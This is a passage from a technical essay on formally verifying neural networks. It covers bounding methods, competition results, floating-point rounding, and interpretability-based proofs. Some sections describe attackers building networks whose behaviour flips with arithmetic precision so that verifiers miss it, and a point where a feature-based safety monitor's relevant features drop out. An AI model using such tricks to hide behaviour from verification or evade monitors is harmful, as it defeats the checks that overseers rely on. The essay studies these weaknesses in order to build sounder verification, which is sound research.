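a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(2x), f(x) = a − b/2.

The claim is that f(x) lies between −0.1 and 0.1 for every x from −1 to 1. In fact, f(x) is always 0, because doubling a number before a ReLU and halving it afterwards changes nothing. The verifier has to prove that the difference is small.

**Interval bounds** follow the range of each value through the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, a is between 0 and 1. 2x is between −2 and 2, so b is between 0 and 2 and b/2 is between 0 and 1. Subtracting one range from the other shows only that f(x) is between −1 and 1, because the calculation allows a to be 1 while b is 0, although both depend on the same x. Centaur's GL avoided this problem in its additions by keeping the shared variable in both expressions.

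**Linear relaxation** also keeps x, but replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. If the ReLU's input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b/2 is at least αx, so

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx.

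With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 1 at x = 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = ½, the x terms cancel and leave an upper bound of 0.5. The same argument with the lines exchanged gives a lower bound of −0.5. This halves the range, but the claim requires a bound of 0.1, and no other slope gives a tighter one than 0.5.

**Branch and bound** splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds in each. If x is at least 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so f(x) = x − 2x/2 = 0. If x is at most 0, both ReLUs output 0, so f(x) is again 0, which proves the claim. In a larger network, the verifier would stop working on any case whose bounds were tight enough and split the others again. A network verifier chooses its cases as it goes, unlike Hunt and Swords, who chose the 138 cases for their single-precision adder proof in advance.

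A verifier can split the range of an input instead of a ReLU. This works well for a network with five inputs but badly for one that takes an image with thousands of pixel values, so some tools split inputs on small networks and ReLUs on large ones.

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete, and here they would return "unknown". A verifier for ReLU networks becomes complete if it has time to make enough splits.

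### Why the cases multiply

One split was enough in the example because both ReLUs bend at x = 0. In most networks, ReLUs bend in different places, and k undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a million for k = 20.

A ReLU needs no split if its input stays on one side of zero throughout the region. Enlarging the region leaves fewer such ReLUs, which is one reason so many published proofs cover only tiny neighbourhoods.

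The number of cases also depends on how the network represents its function. Suppose a ReLU's input z is always between 1 and 3, so that it simply returns z. One could replace it with

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

which also equals z but contains two ReLUs that can each be on or off. A tool called ReluSplitter uses this general idea to turn easy verification problems into harder ones without changing what the network computes.

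In the worst case, nobody knows a fast method. Katz and colleagues proved in their Reluplex paper that the problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. One can see why by turning a logical formula into a network. Let each input between 0 and 1 stand for a true-or-false variable. For the clause "p or not q or r", count the true parts with s = p + (1 − q) + r. Then ReLU(1 − s) is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these values over all the clauses, so for inputs of 0 and 1 it equals 1 only if every clause is true. The second output rules out fractions by adding up

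p − ReLU(2p − 1)

for all the variables, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 is therefore a solution to the formula. A verifier that could always answer such queries quickly could also solve every logic puzzle of this form quickly.

The SAT problems that Centaur's tools solved are NP-complete too, so that theorem does not explain why hardware proofs work better. One difference is that a circuit and its specification often have matching intermediate values, while a robustness query has none because its specification only restricts the network's final answer.

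### The competition results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost and normally allow six hours for all the instances in a benchmark. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

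Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 instances in the main track, and NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU) and searches for good slopes like the α in the example.

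The main track grew to 3,373 instances in 2026, with 13 tools taking part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the instances, or 94 percent. Vibecheck solved 92 percent and PyRAT 79 percent. The table shows a selection of the benchmarks, and each time limit applies to a single instance.

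| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Property | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten collision-avoidance properties | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
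| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

An instance counts as solved if the solver either proves the property or finds a counterexample. In the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. On a benchmark of traffic-sign networks, it solved 36 of 45 instances, all by finding counterexamples.

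The tools have become much better at ACAS Xu. Reluplex timed out on five of its queries in 2017, but three tools now settle all 186 instances within two minutes each. The 2026 competition also had an extended track, which included some queries that only the newer VNN-LIB format can express. Among these were 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

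The number of weights is a poor guide to how difficult a network is to verify. One of the smallest networks in the competition, which concerns the stability of a drone controller, has 275 weights, yet only two tools proved any of its properties. The largest, VGG-16, has half a million times as many weights, and α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable.

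A wider network can be much harder to verify. In a 2026 benchmark, α,β-CROWN was given 10,000 robustness properties for each of six image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. For CIFAR-10, it timed out on 658 properties of one network and 1,433 of a wider version. When each pixel was allowed to change more, however, the two versions had almost the same number of timeouts, 134 and 132. All six networks had been trained with methods intended to make such proofs easier.

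The 94 percent figure also depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, still solved 46 percent. On the benchmark drawn from the six image networks, which was designed to include hard cases, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60.

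### How far this is from a language model

The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. They are also transformers, whose attention layers multiply computed values together, so a verifier needs bounds for more than ReLUs. The models in the vision transformer benchmark had to be shrunk to two or three layers, with one standard operation replaced by a simpler one. Even then, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances unsolved.

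The safeNLP benchmark shows roughly what researchers can currently verify about language. One of its two small networks recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, took the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and asked whether the network labels every point in the box correctly.

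A proof covers only the small network, which has 128 hidden units, and a new rewording might fall outside the box. The designers suggest using verified networks of this kind to filter a larger system's inputs. That is a realistic use of current tools, but the proof would not restrict what the language model behind the filter does with the inputs it receives.

### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for incorrect results in 2026:

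| Tool | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These figures combine false claims of proof with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer, for example, blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

False proofs may be more common than the table suggests. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox openly exploits this. It samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports a property as proved if none of them violates it. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 it reported 1,122 properties as proved, the third-highest total, and received 55 penalties. When the organisers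 recalculated the results with a tolerance of one millionth for counterexamples, its penalties rose to 437.

The vision transformer results have a similar problem. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than any other tool. Its method may be better, but these results cannot confirm that. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have done just as well.

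Two benchmarks check whether verifiers give correct answers. SoundnessBench contains properties with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there. SAT ReLU consists of 100 random logical formulas written as networks. Half of the formulas have solutions, and the organisers know which ones. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this benchmark.

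### Certificates for network proofs

A certificate would let a user accept a proof without trusting the verifier. For a SAT solver, the certificate is a list of resolution steps. For branch and bound, it can be a list of cases with a short calculation for each. The two-ReLU example needs two entries:

| Case | Known equations | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | a = x and b = 2x | First equation minus half the second gives a − b/2 = 0 |
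| x ≤ 0 | a = 0 and b = 0 | First equation minus half the second gives a − b/2 = 0 |

A checker has to confirm that the cases cover every x from −1 to 1 and that the equations apply in each case. It then multiplies and adds the equations using exact fractions. In a larger proof, most entries would combine inequalities, but checking them would still need only simple arithmetic. The checker doesn't have to reproduce how the verifier chose its cases or slopes, so it can be a much smaller program. But the certificate can be enormous, because it needs an entry for every case that branch and bound leaves at the end.

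VNN-COMP does not require certificates. Ladner and colleagues cite recent research on producing them and call requiring them "a longer term goal", as the 2025 report did. The case for requiring them is growing because AI can now write competitive verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. It came second and received no penalties in the main track, which is good evidence that it works. Certificates would let others check its results regardless of how it was written.

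Another approach is to make the verifier simple enough to prove correct, as Swords and Davis did with GL. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examines a tool of this kind by Tobler and colleagues. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change. Let the margin be the gap between the highest score and another score. If moving the input by a distance ε can change the margin by at most L × ε, then the label cannot change as long as

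margin > L × ε

for every other label. With a margin of 3, an L of 8 and an ε of 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 2.4, so the label is safe.

Once the tool has L, this check takes milliseconds, and recent work has applied the technique to models with billions of parameters. But L must hold for the whole input space and is usually an overestimate, so the check rejects many robust inputs.

### When the arithmetic changes

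The theorem behind Tobler and colleagues' tool concerns a network that calculates with real numbers. Actual chips generally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and they round after each operation. Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. With three decimal digits, for example,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

In the first sum, rounding removes each 0.4 as it is added, while in the second the two 0.4s are added together first and their total is large enough to change the last digit. A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, so the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library or the number of inputs the GPU handles at once.

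At VNN-COMP in 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different machines, and violate the property on only one of them. Allowing a tolerance caused another problem, because one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample valid only within the tolerance. Since 2026 a counterexample has had to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If its output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but tools that claimed a proof lose none. The organisers also specified which software version is used for checking.

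Rounding can invalidate a proof even when the verifier has no bugs. Murray looked for pairs of inputs that were within the certified distance of each other but that a network using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic labelled differently. He found them for all three image networks on which Tobler and colleagues had tested their tool. The distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, he found no counterexample for any certified test image.

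The result changed when he altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. In real arithmetic the altered networks were almost the same as the originals, and the one for handwritten digits still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, against 98.40 percent before. The tool went on issuing certificates at the usual distances, and some were now false:

| Altered network | Certified test images with a counterexample | Share of certified images |
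|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 24 | 0.25% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 204 | 2.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 370 | 7.9% |

The search was incomplete, so there may be more.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can build networks whose behaviour depends on the precision of the arithmetic or on the order of additions. One network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. They tried ten verifier configurations, including several versions of α,β-CROWN's predecessor, and none reliably detected the bad behaviour. Many of these verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but only to get correct bounds on the network in real-number arithmetic, not on the network as it runs in floating point.

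These attacks require control over the weights, so someone who trains and verifies a network in-house has little reason to worry about them. They are a concern for a regulator or customer who receives both a network and its proof from a supplier. The accidental errors in Murray's tests are much less alarming, but he points out that a verifier using real arithmetic cannot distinguish an ordinary network from an altered one.

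### Adding an allowance for rounding

Murray corrects the problem by dividing the proof in two. The first part keeps the Lipschitz constant of the real-number network. The second proves a limit δ on how far rounding can move any output, for every input within ε of the one under test. In simplified form, the check becomes

margin > L × ε + 4δ.

The factor of 4 comes from comparing margins at two inputs, since each margin involves two scores and each score may be wrong by δ. In the earlier example, the margin exceeds L × ε by 0.6, so the certificate still holds if δ is below 0.15. For an altered network, δ would be much larger and the check would correctly fail.

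This is similar to how Centaur used a uop specification. One lemma shows that the real-number network has the required property with some margin, and the other shows that the implementation stays close enough to that network. The first lemma needs this margin because the implementation differs slightly from the real-number network. Centaur didn't need one because its specifications include the rounding, so it could require the circuit to match them exactly.

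Murray's tool rejected every certificate for which he had found a counterexample. It handled whole test sets, including one with 500,000 entries, at a few milliseconds per input. It rejected few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where additional measurements before deployment recovered most of them. He proved the theory in Rocq, but the tool itself is a separate, unproved Python implementation. The method covers fully connected networks with ReLUs or similarly simple activation functions, and smooth ones would need further work.

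Szász and colleagues think that any verifier that is sound in practice will need strong assumptions about the machine, since a complete search through the possible orders of addition would be too expensive. A general limit on rounding error avoids that search at the cost of some precision. When a computer adds n numbers in any order, the error is at most about

n × u × (the sum of their sizes),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 numbers whose sizes total 100, that is about 0.006. Another option is to use whole numbers, as some compressed networks do, because adding them gives the same answer in any order unless the total overflows.

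### The equations as a specification

Running code can differ from the network in a proof in other ways besides rounding. A verifier reads a file that software has translated from the trained network. For deployment, a compiler turns the network into kernels, small programs for a GPU, and may divide the work among several GPUs. Cordeiro and colleagues see two acceptable solutions: verify the deployed program, or prove that guarantees about the idealised network carry over to it.

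The second solution is almost the same as the processor method. The network's equations take the place of the ISA, and the compiled code takes the place of the chip. Even a stop-sign detector has a complete specification for this lemma, because its equations give one output for every input. A different lemma covers whether that output correctly identifies a stop sign.

Consider a layer with one unit and four inputs, divided between two GPUs. The equation is

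y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + c).

The first GPU computes p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the second computes q = w₃x₃ + w₄x₄. The program then adds p, q and c and applies the ReLU. Symbolic simulation would run this program with variables for all the inputs and weights. The expression inside the ReLU is the same sum as in the equation, so the outputs are equal in real arithmetic.

The same comparison exposes mistakes that tests can miss:

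- If both GPUs add c, the expression contains 2c instead of c. Every test of a network with c = 0 would pass.
- If each GPU applies the ReLU before the results are added, the program computes ReLU(p) + ReLU(q). With p = 3, q = −2 and c = 0, that gives 3 instead of 1.

This proof doesn't need to consider whether the ReLU is on or off. A solver can treat it as an uninterpreted function, as Manolios and Srinivasan did with the arithmetic unit in their pipelines, because equal inputs give equal outputs. The work therefore grows with the number of different operations in the program, without the exponential case splits of a robustness proof. Identical layers can share a lemma. The proof also holds for any weights, so it can cover a network far too large for a robustness verifier.

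Compilers make the comparison harder by rearranging calculations in more complicated ways. They also divide large arrays into blocks, and a mistake may appear only when an array's length is not a multiple of the block size. Checking a program on small arrays is faster, but someone then has to prove that the result extends to the sizes used in practice. Because rearranging a sum can change its rounding, a proof of equality in real arithmetic also needs an allowance like Murray's δ before it applies to the actual outputs.

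Verifying the running program avoids this division, but it is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extracts networks as plain C code and gives them to general software verifiers, which model every rounding step exactly. The approach works in principle, but the paper concludes that existing tools are "not yet ready to cope with the scale of the problem". It proposes giving the tools better support for mathematical libraries and adapting branch and bound to floating-point code.

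The chip's arithmetic circuits are at the bottom of the chain. Murray's proof assumes that each operation returns the floating-point number nearest to the exact answer, and Centaur proved theorems of this kind about its adders and multipliers. Some systems break this rounding rule by replacing extremely small results with zero. Murray gives a version of his theory for them, but the Rocq proof does not cover it, so a reviewer needs to know which rule the deployed system follows.

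## Splitting a proof inside a network

Centaur could split its proof at the micro-operations because the chip's designers had given each one a meaning. A trained network also passes values from one part to the next, and one could split a proof at any of those points, but nobody assigned the values a meaning. Whoever splits the proof has to find a statement that is true of the first part's outputs and strong enough to prove the second part correct.

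### Why layer boundaries are weak interfaces

The easiest place to split the proof is between two layers. In the network with two ReLUs that cancel, where a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(2x) and the output is a − b/2, a lemma that gives only the separate ranges of a and b is too weak. The lemma b = 2a is much better because it implies that the output is exactly 0. Knowing where to split the proof doesn't reveal this lemma, and in a large network the right one might relate thousands of values.

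The search would be easier if each unit had its own meaning, as a register holding an operand does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, explain that units in language models activate in unpredictable patterns that match no concept a person would recognise. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several of them. This invented example stores three concepts in two numbers:

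| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Invoice | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the first number is −0.5, the concept could be "invoice" or "Tuesday". The two numbers together identify the concept only if one concept is present at a time. An invoice dated Tuesday gives −1 and 0, the negative of the pair for "cat".

The design of language models adds another difficulty. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each block of the model changes this list h in two steps:

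```
h′     = h  + attention(h)
next h = h′ + MLP(h′)
```

The attention layer moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, so a value from the first block can stay there until the tenth block uses it. The boundary between two blocks therefore carries whatever any later block may need, for every task the model can do, whereas a uop in the processor carries one operation and its operands.

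### Causal abstraction

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Its closest counterpart to the commuting diagram is causal abstraction, which relates a network to a simpler model that a person can read. In the version that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe, one divides the network's units into groups and matches each group to a variable in the readable model. Changing a group must then have the same effect as changing its variable:

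```
network run ------ change a group of units ------> changed network run
     |                                                     |
 translate                                             translate
     |                                                     |
     v                                                     v
readable model --- change the matching variable --> changed readable model
```

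Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it first computes s = a + b, stores s in a particular group of units, and then computes s + c. We can test this by running the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then repeating the first run with that group's values replaced by those from the second. If the claim is true, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Comparing answers on ordinary inputs can't test the claim, because a network that adds b and c first would also output 6 for 1, 2, 3.

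Burch and Dill's condition covers every machine state, but a causal abstraction is usually tested only on a sample of inputs and changes. Researchers also have to invent the readable model by studying the network, though a proof that uses this model need not be circular if the final theorem compares the network's answers with an independent reference function.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network's mechanism can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention layer and no MLP. The task has an obvious reference function and about 16.8 million possible inputs.

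The theorem is that a network answers correctly on at least a certain share of all inputs. One part of the proof is a program that computes this share from the weights. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the computed share never exceeds the true accuracy. A mistaken explanation of the network can therefore make the computed share too low to be useful, but it can't make the theorem false. Hosabettu's completion functions have the same safeguard.

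The attention layer in these networks gives each of the four numbers a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. The layer then copies the numbers into the output scores in proportion to their weights. For the input 50, 49, 20, 10, about 77 percent of the weight goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49. For 50, 49, 49, 49, only about 53 percent goes to 50, so inputs like this one leave the least room for error.

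The first short proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. For the input 12, 50, 31, 20, for example, Gross and colleagues prove that a network must give the right answer if it does so for certain simpler inputs. These also have 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, but their other places contain only 50, 20 and at most one of 12 and 31. The network does no worse on the original input than on the worst of these. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³.

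Still shorter proofs treat parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Bound the parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention weights and the direct path from input to output | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
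| Bound the parts separately, without regrouping | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. After that, small reductions in work lose a great deal of accuracy.

The regrouping in the last row deals with parts that depend on the same number. Suppose two parts f and g both depend on y:

| y | f | g | f + g |
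|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| 2 | −4 | 5 | 1 |

The sum is always 1, but adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives −8. In the network, g also depends slightly on another number. Gross and colleagues therefore average g for each y and add that average to f before finding the lowest value. In this example the result is again 1. Without this regrouping, the proved accuracy falls by half, because the proof leaves out a connection that the network uses.

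The experiment shows that a proof can take far less computation when the mechanism is known. But the network is tiny, and Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because those were the longest for which they could still check every case. A guarantee of 95 percent accuracy is also a much weaker result than Centaur's uop lemmas, each of which covers every operand.

### Errors that compound

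The shorter proofs lose accuracy because the explanation fits the network only approximately. The attention weights come from a table that is the product of four matrices. The strongest pattern in this table, which gives more weight to larger numbers, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the table with that pattern causes only a small error.

But multiplying out the matrices takes time, so a shorter proof would simplify each matrix first. Each simplification introduces a small error, and multiplying the matrices combines these errors. Gross and colleagues did not know why the errors don't build up in the real network, so their proof had to assume they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the theorem trivial.

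Simple addition shows the same effect. If 100 steps each contribute an error of 0.01 with a random sign, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show that the errors never all have the same sign. In a deep network, later layers can also magnify earlier errors.

A processor proof avoids this because its lemmas are exact equations. Centaur can replace a uop's circuit with its specification a thousand times in one micro-program without introducing any error. With approximate lemmas, each piece can add error, so dividing a proof further can make it weaker.

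Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical behaviour. These would be easier to obtain but would not rule out a rare failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a gold standard for judging explanations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds from them for much larger models.

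### Modular addition

The network that finds the largest of four numbers has no MLP, the part of a transformer that is hardest to explain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP in a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and wraps around at 59, as a clock does at 12. Earlier researchers had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

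Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Each of its 512 units has an angle φ and contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. With enough rectangles, the total approaches

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle, a and b are the inputs, and c is a possible answer. The frequency k is a multiple of 2π/59, so the right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The network combines a few frequencies to make the correct answer stand out.

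With this explanation, Yip and colleagues could prove a limit on the layer's error without running every pair of inputs. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved limits were between 48 and 70 percent of the size of the integral, while the actual errors were between 3 and 5 percent. A meaningless explanation would not give a limit below 100 percent, so the proof shows that the integral explains something about the layer. But the limits are more than ten times too large, because some rectangles are too wide and their neighbours too narrow, and Yip and colleagues had no quick way to prove how far these errors cancel.

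### Two explanations of one network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use another case to show why interpretability needs stricter tests. Two teams had studied networks trained to combine elements of a group, a mathematical structure with an operation like addition. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, and the network has to predict the result of doing one rearrangement and then a second. The teams published incompatible accounts of how the networks do this.

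Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Prove by how much the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its other scores. Its symmetry means that a single run is enough.
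3. Bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3.

The idealised network is an intermediate model, like Lee and Kang's simple in-order core. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of 100 trained networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the 100. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair.

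When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks behind these failures, they often found that the weights lacked the structure their explanation required. They also wrote a proof based on one of the earlier explanations, in which each unit responds in the same way to whole classes of rearrangements. That proof guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks, although they acknowledge that a better proof based on the same idea might guarantee more.

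The original evidence for that earlier explanation came from changing values inside the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which the explanation could not be right, and the results again supported it. Passing a few such tests is therefore weak evidence for a causal abstraction.

### Replacement networks

Nobody has a comparable explanation of a whole language model. Researchers train replacement networks whose units are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder takes the residual stream at one point, passes it through a very wide layer in which few units are active, and is trained to reconstruct it. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP and is trained to produce the same output. The units in the wide layer are called features. Another language model usually labels each feature based on text that activates it.

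OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream. One sparse autoencoder for it has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time. A list of 74 labelled features is a language model's closest equivalent to the operands of a uop. A proof could use this list as an internal interface only if the replacement network reliably matched the model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, published the first formal bounds on this match for language models in September 2026. They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP over a region H if

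‖MLP(h) − transcoder(h)‖ ≤ δ for every h in H,

where the left-hand side is the largest difference in any one number. For a sparse autoencoder, h itself takes the place of MLP(h). Xiang and Shao compared a compressed network with its original in the same way.

To choose H, Ladner and Althoff reword a sentence in several ways, record the residual stream for one word in each version, and take the smallest box that contains all the results. The true δ lies between the smallest bound a verifier can prove and the largest difference an attack can find. A typical proof for one sentence and one layer takes about a minute and a half on a laptop, and the method also works on a replacement network with 131,072 features.

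For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the typical δ at layer 1 was below 1. It grew in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff consider the match too poor for meaningful interpretation. The differences found by the attack also grew, so loose bounds can't fully explain the increase in δ.

### What retraining achieved

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the difference that the verifier computes. This reduced the proved limit by about 90 percent, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14.

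The improvement is large, but the median limit was still about 50. In the median test region, no number in the residual stream moves more than 0.7 from its central value. A program that always returned the centre of the box would therefore be more accurate there than the proof guarantees for the retrained autoencoder. The autoencoder may be much more accurate than its limit guarantees, but the limit alone gives little reason to trust it.

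Ladner and Althoff also compared the original and retrained autoencoders on boxes with the same radius in every direction. These are the median limits:

| Radius of the box | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining made the limit almost three times as large in the smallest boxes. It traded some accuracy on ordinary inputs for better behaviour over wider regions.

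The proof could guarantee for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that they would stay among the top 20 throughout the region. More may stay there than the proof could show. Ladner and Althoff attribute the features' instability mainly to GPT-2, whose prediction of the next word changed for 21 percent of the sentences when they replaced one word with a synonym.

In another example, a feature-based safety monitor examines a request about culturing a biological sample. On the original sentence, four of the eight strongest features concern biology. Inside the box around the sentence's rewordings, the attack found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. That point is a list of numbers that might not correspond to any sentence, so although the proof fails for this region, a user may not be able to evade the monitor.

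Even if the replacement network matched the original perfectly, it might have no feature for something dangerous, as Ladner and Althoff point out. A perfect match also wouldn't establish that a feature labelled "mold growth" responds to mold growth and nothing else, because δ-equivalence only compares numbers.

### Verifying a model block by block

The results so far concern one layer at a time, and each begins with a box around sampled values. Ladner and Althoff propose joining them into a proof about a whole model. Each block would have a contract that if its input lies in one box, its output lies in the next. The first box would contain every allowed rewording of the sentence. If each output box fitted inside the next block's input box, the contracts would link together, and the bounds on the replacement networks would hold for every block.

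When a link fails, an engineer could use more computing time to find a tighter bound. The engineer could also enlarge the next box, though this makes the following proofs harder, or retrain the block to give a narrower range of outputs, which makes them easier.

Nobody has completed such a chain. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small, which Ladner and Althoff describe as "a bit too small". In their measurements, shown in the table above, increasing the radius fivefold from 0.1 to 0.5 made the proved limit about 160 times as large for the original autoencoder and 190 times as large for the retrained one. This suggests that larger boxes alone would produce a chain of nearly meaningless bounds. The model, the replacement networks or the verifier would have to improve considerably first.

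### Compiling a network from a program

One way to get clean interfaces is to choose them before building the network. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues did this in *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention layers and MLPs can compute.

For example, a program can calculate what share of the letters so far are x. On the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled network, an early step writes 1 for each x and 0 for every other letter, and an attention layer then averages these values. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, so anyone who has the program knows what the values there mean.

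A proof about a compiled network could follow the source program, with one lemma for each operation. But someone has to write that program first, which is impossible for tasks such as recognising a stop sign. Compiled networks are mainly useful for testing interpretability methods, because researchers can compare a method's explanation with the known program.

### Training with fewer connections

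Gao and colleagues at OpenAI let training find the algorithm but restrict how the network can store it. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each unit has few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread a concept over many units.

They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze every other part at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted the training text equally well.

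One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its main steps use two values:

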